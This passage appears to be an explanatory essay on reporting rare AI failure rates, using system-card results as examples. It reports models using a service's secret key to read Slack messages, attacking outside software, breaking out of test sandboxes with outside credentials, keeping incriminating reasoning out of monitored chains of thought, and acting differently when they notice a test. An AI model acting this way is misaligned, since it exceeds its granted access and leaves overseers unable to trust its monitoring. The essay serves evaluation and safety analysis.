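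The 99.9th percentile is about the highest the test can measure, because putting an upper limit on it requires 2,995 runs. To lower the limit on the catastrophe rate to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million runs without a catastrophe. It could instead extrapolate from less serious failures, but it should then state the tail distribution it assumed beside the result and keep both separate from the measured figures.

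The developer should write "up to 1,000 in a million" beside the zero, given how people read ranges. "No catastrophic outcomes observed" is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that none will happen.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

AI developers publish *system cards*, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The closest match to the model report is a simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. Another model simulated the agent's tool responses.

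| Item | What OpenAI gives | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Past coding tasks from its own staff | Rates for outside customers |
| Unit of a run | One new final turn | Rates for whole tasks |
| Severity scale | Levels 0 to 4, with examples | The cost of a typical case at each level |
| Runs and dependence | 54,218 tasks | How many came from the same people or projects |
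| Tail | 34 flags at level 3 or above, none at level 4 | Intervals |
| Judge error | A test of how realistic the simulation was | How often the monitor missed or wrongly flagged serious actions in this test |
| Worst run | Four level-3 cases in words | Which case did the most harm |
| Named scenarios | Several, with separate results | Intervals for most of them |

Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

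Astra had 34 flags (0.063% of tasks) and Sol had 73 (0.135%). If the tasks were independent, the 95% intervals would be 0.043% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.106% to 0.169% for Sol. Chance doesn't easily explain a gap this large, though both intervals would be wider if the tasks were related. There were no level-4 flags, which by the $3/n$ rule is compatible with a true rate of up to about 55 in a million.

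These counts also give a percentile of severity. Fewer than 0.1% of Astra's turns reached level 3, so its 99.9th percentile is level 2 or lower, while Sol's is level 3. The scale is too coarse to show more. An expected shortfall, which would average the levels of the worst turns, would make little sense because a level-4 action could do thousands of times as much harm as a level-3 one.

The monitor is a bigger source of doubt than the number of runs. OpenAI identified misaligned actions from the *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), but elsewhere the card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's (invented figures), the true counts would be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would disappear.

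Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but leaving out those tasks can't correct for awareness that a model doesn't write down.

It is also unclear which way this awareness biases a result. OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they would be graded. These models respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even where the measured rates were wrong.

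The card's named scenarios show how much a rate can depend on one instruction. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked open-source software outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12% (95% interval about 9% to 15%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4% (95% interval about 0.05% to 1.4%).

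### Anthropic's rates and verbal judgements

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% interval around 3.1% is about 2.4% to 4.0%, so the result does not show that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5, but the improvement over the two earlier Mythos models is far too large to be chance. None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke this behavior.

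For the most serious outcomes, Anthropic gives its conclusions in words. The Claude Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for that conclusion by claiming that particular dangers are "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". Using words is defensible when no test can measure the probability, and it avoids false precision. But a reader who wants to compare the risk with a limit, or with another developer's estimate, needs to know what range of probabilities each word represents.

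In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi accepts Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. Anthropic could publish that score before testing the next model, just as the office agent's developer fixed its percentiles in advance.
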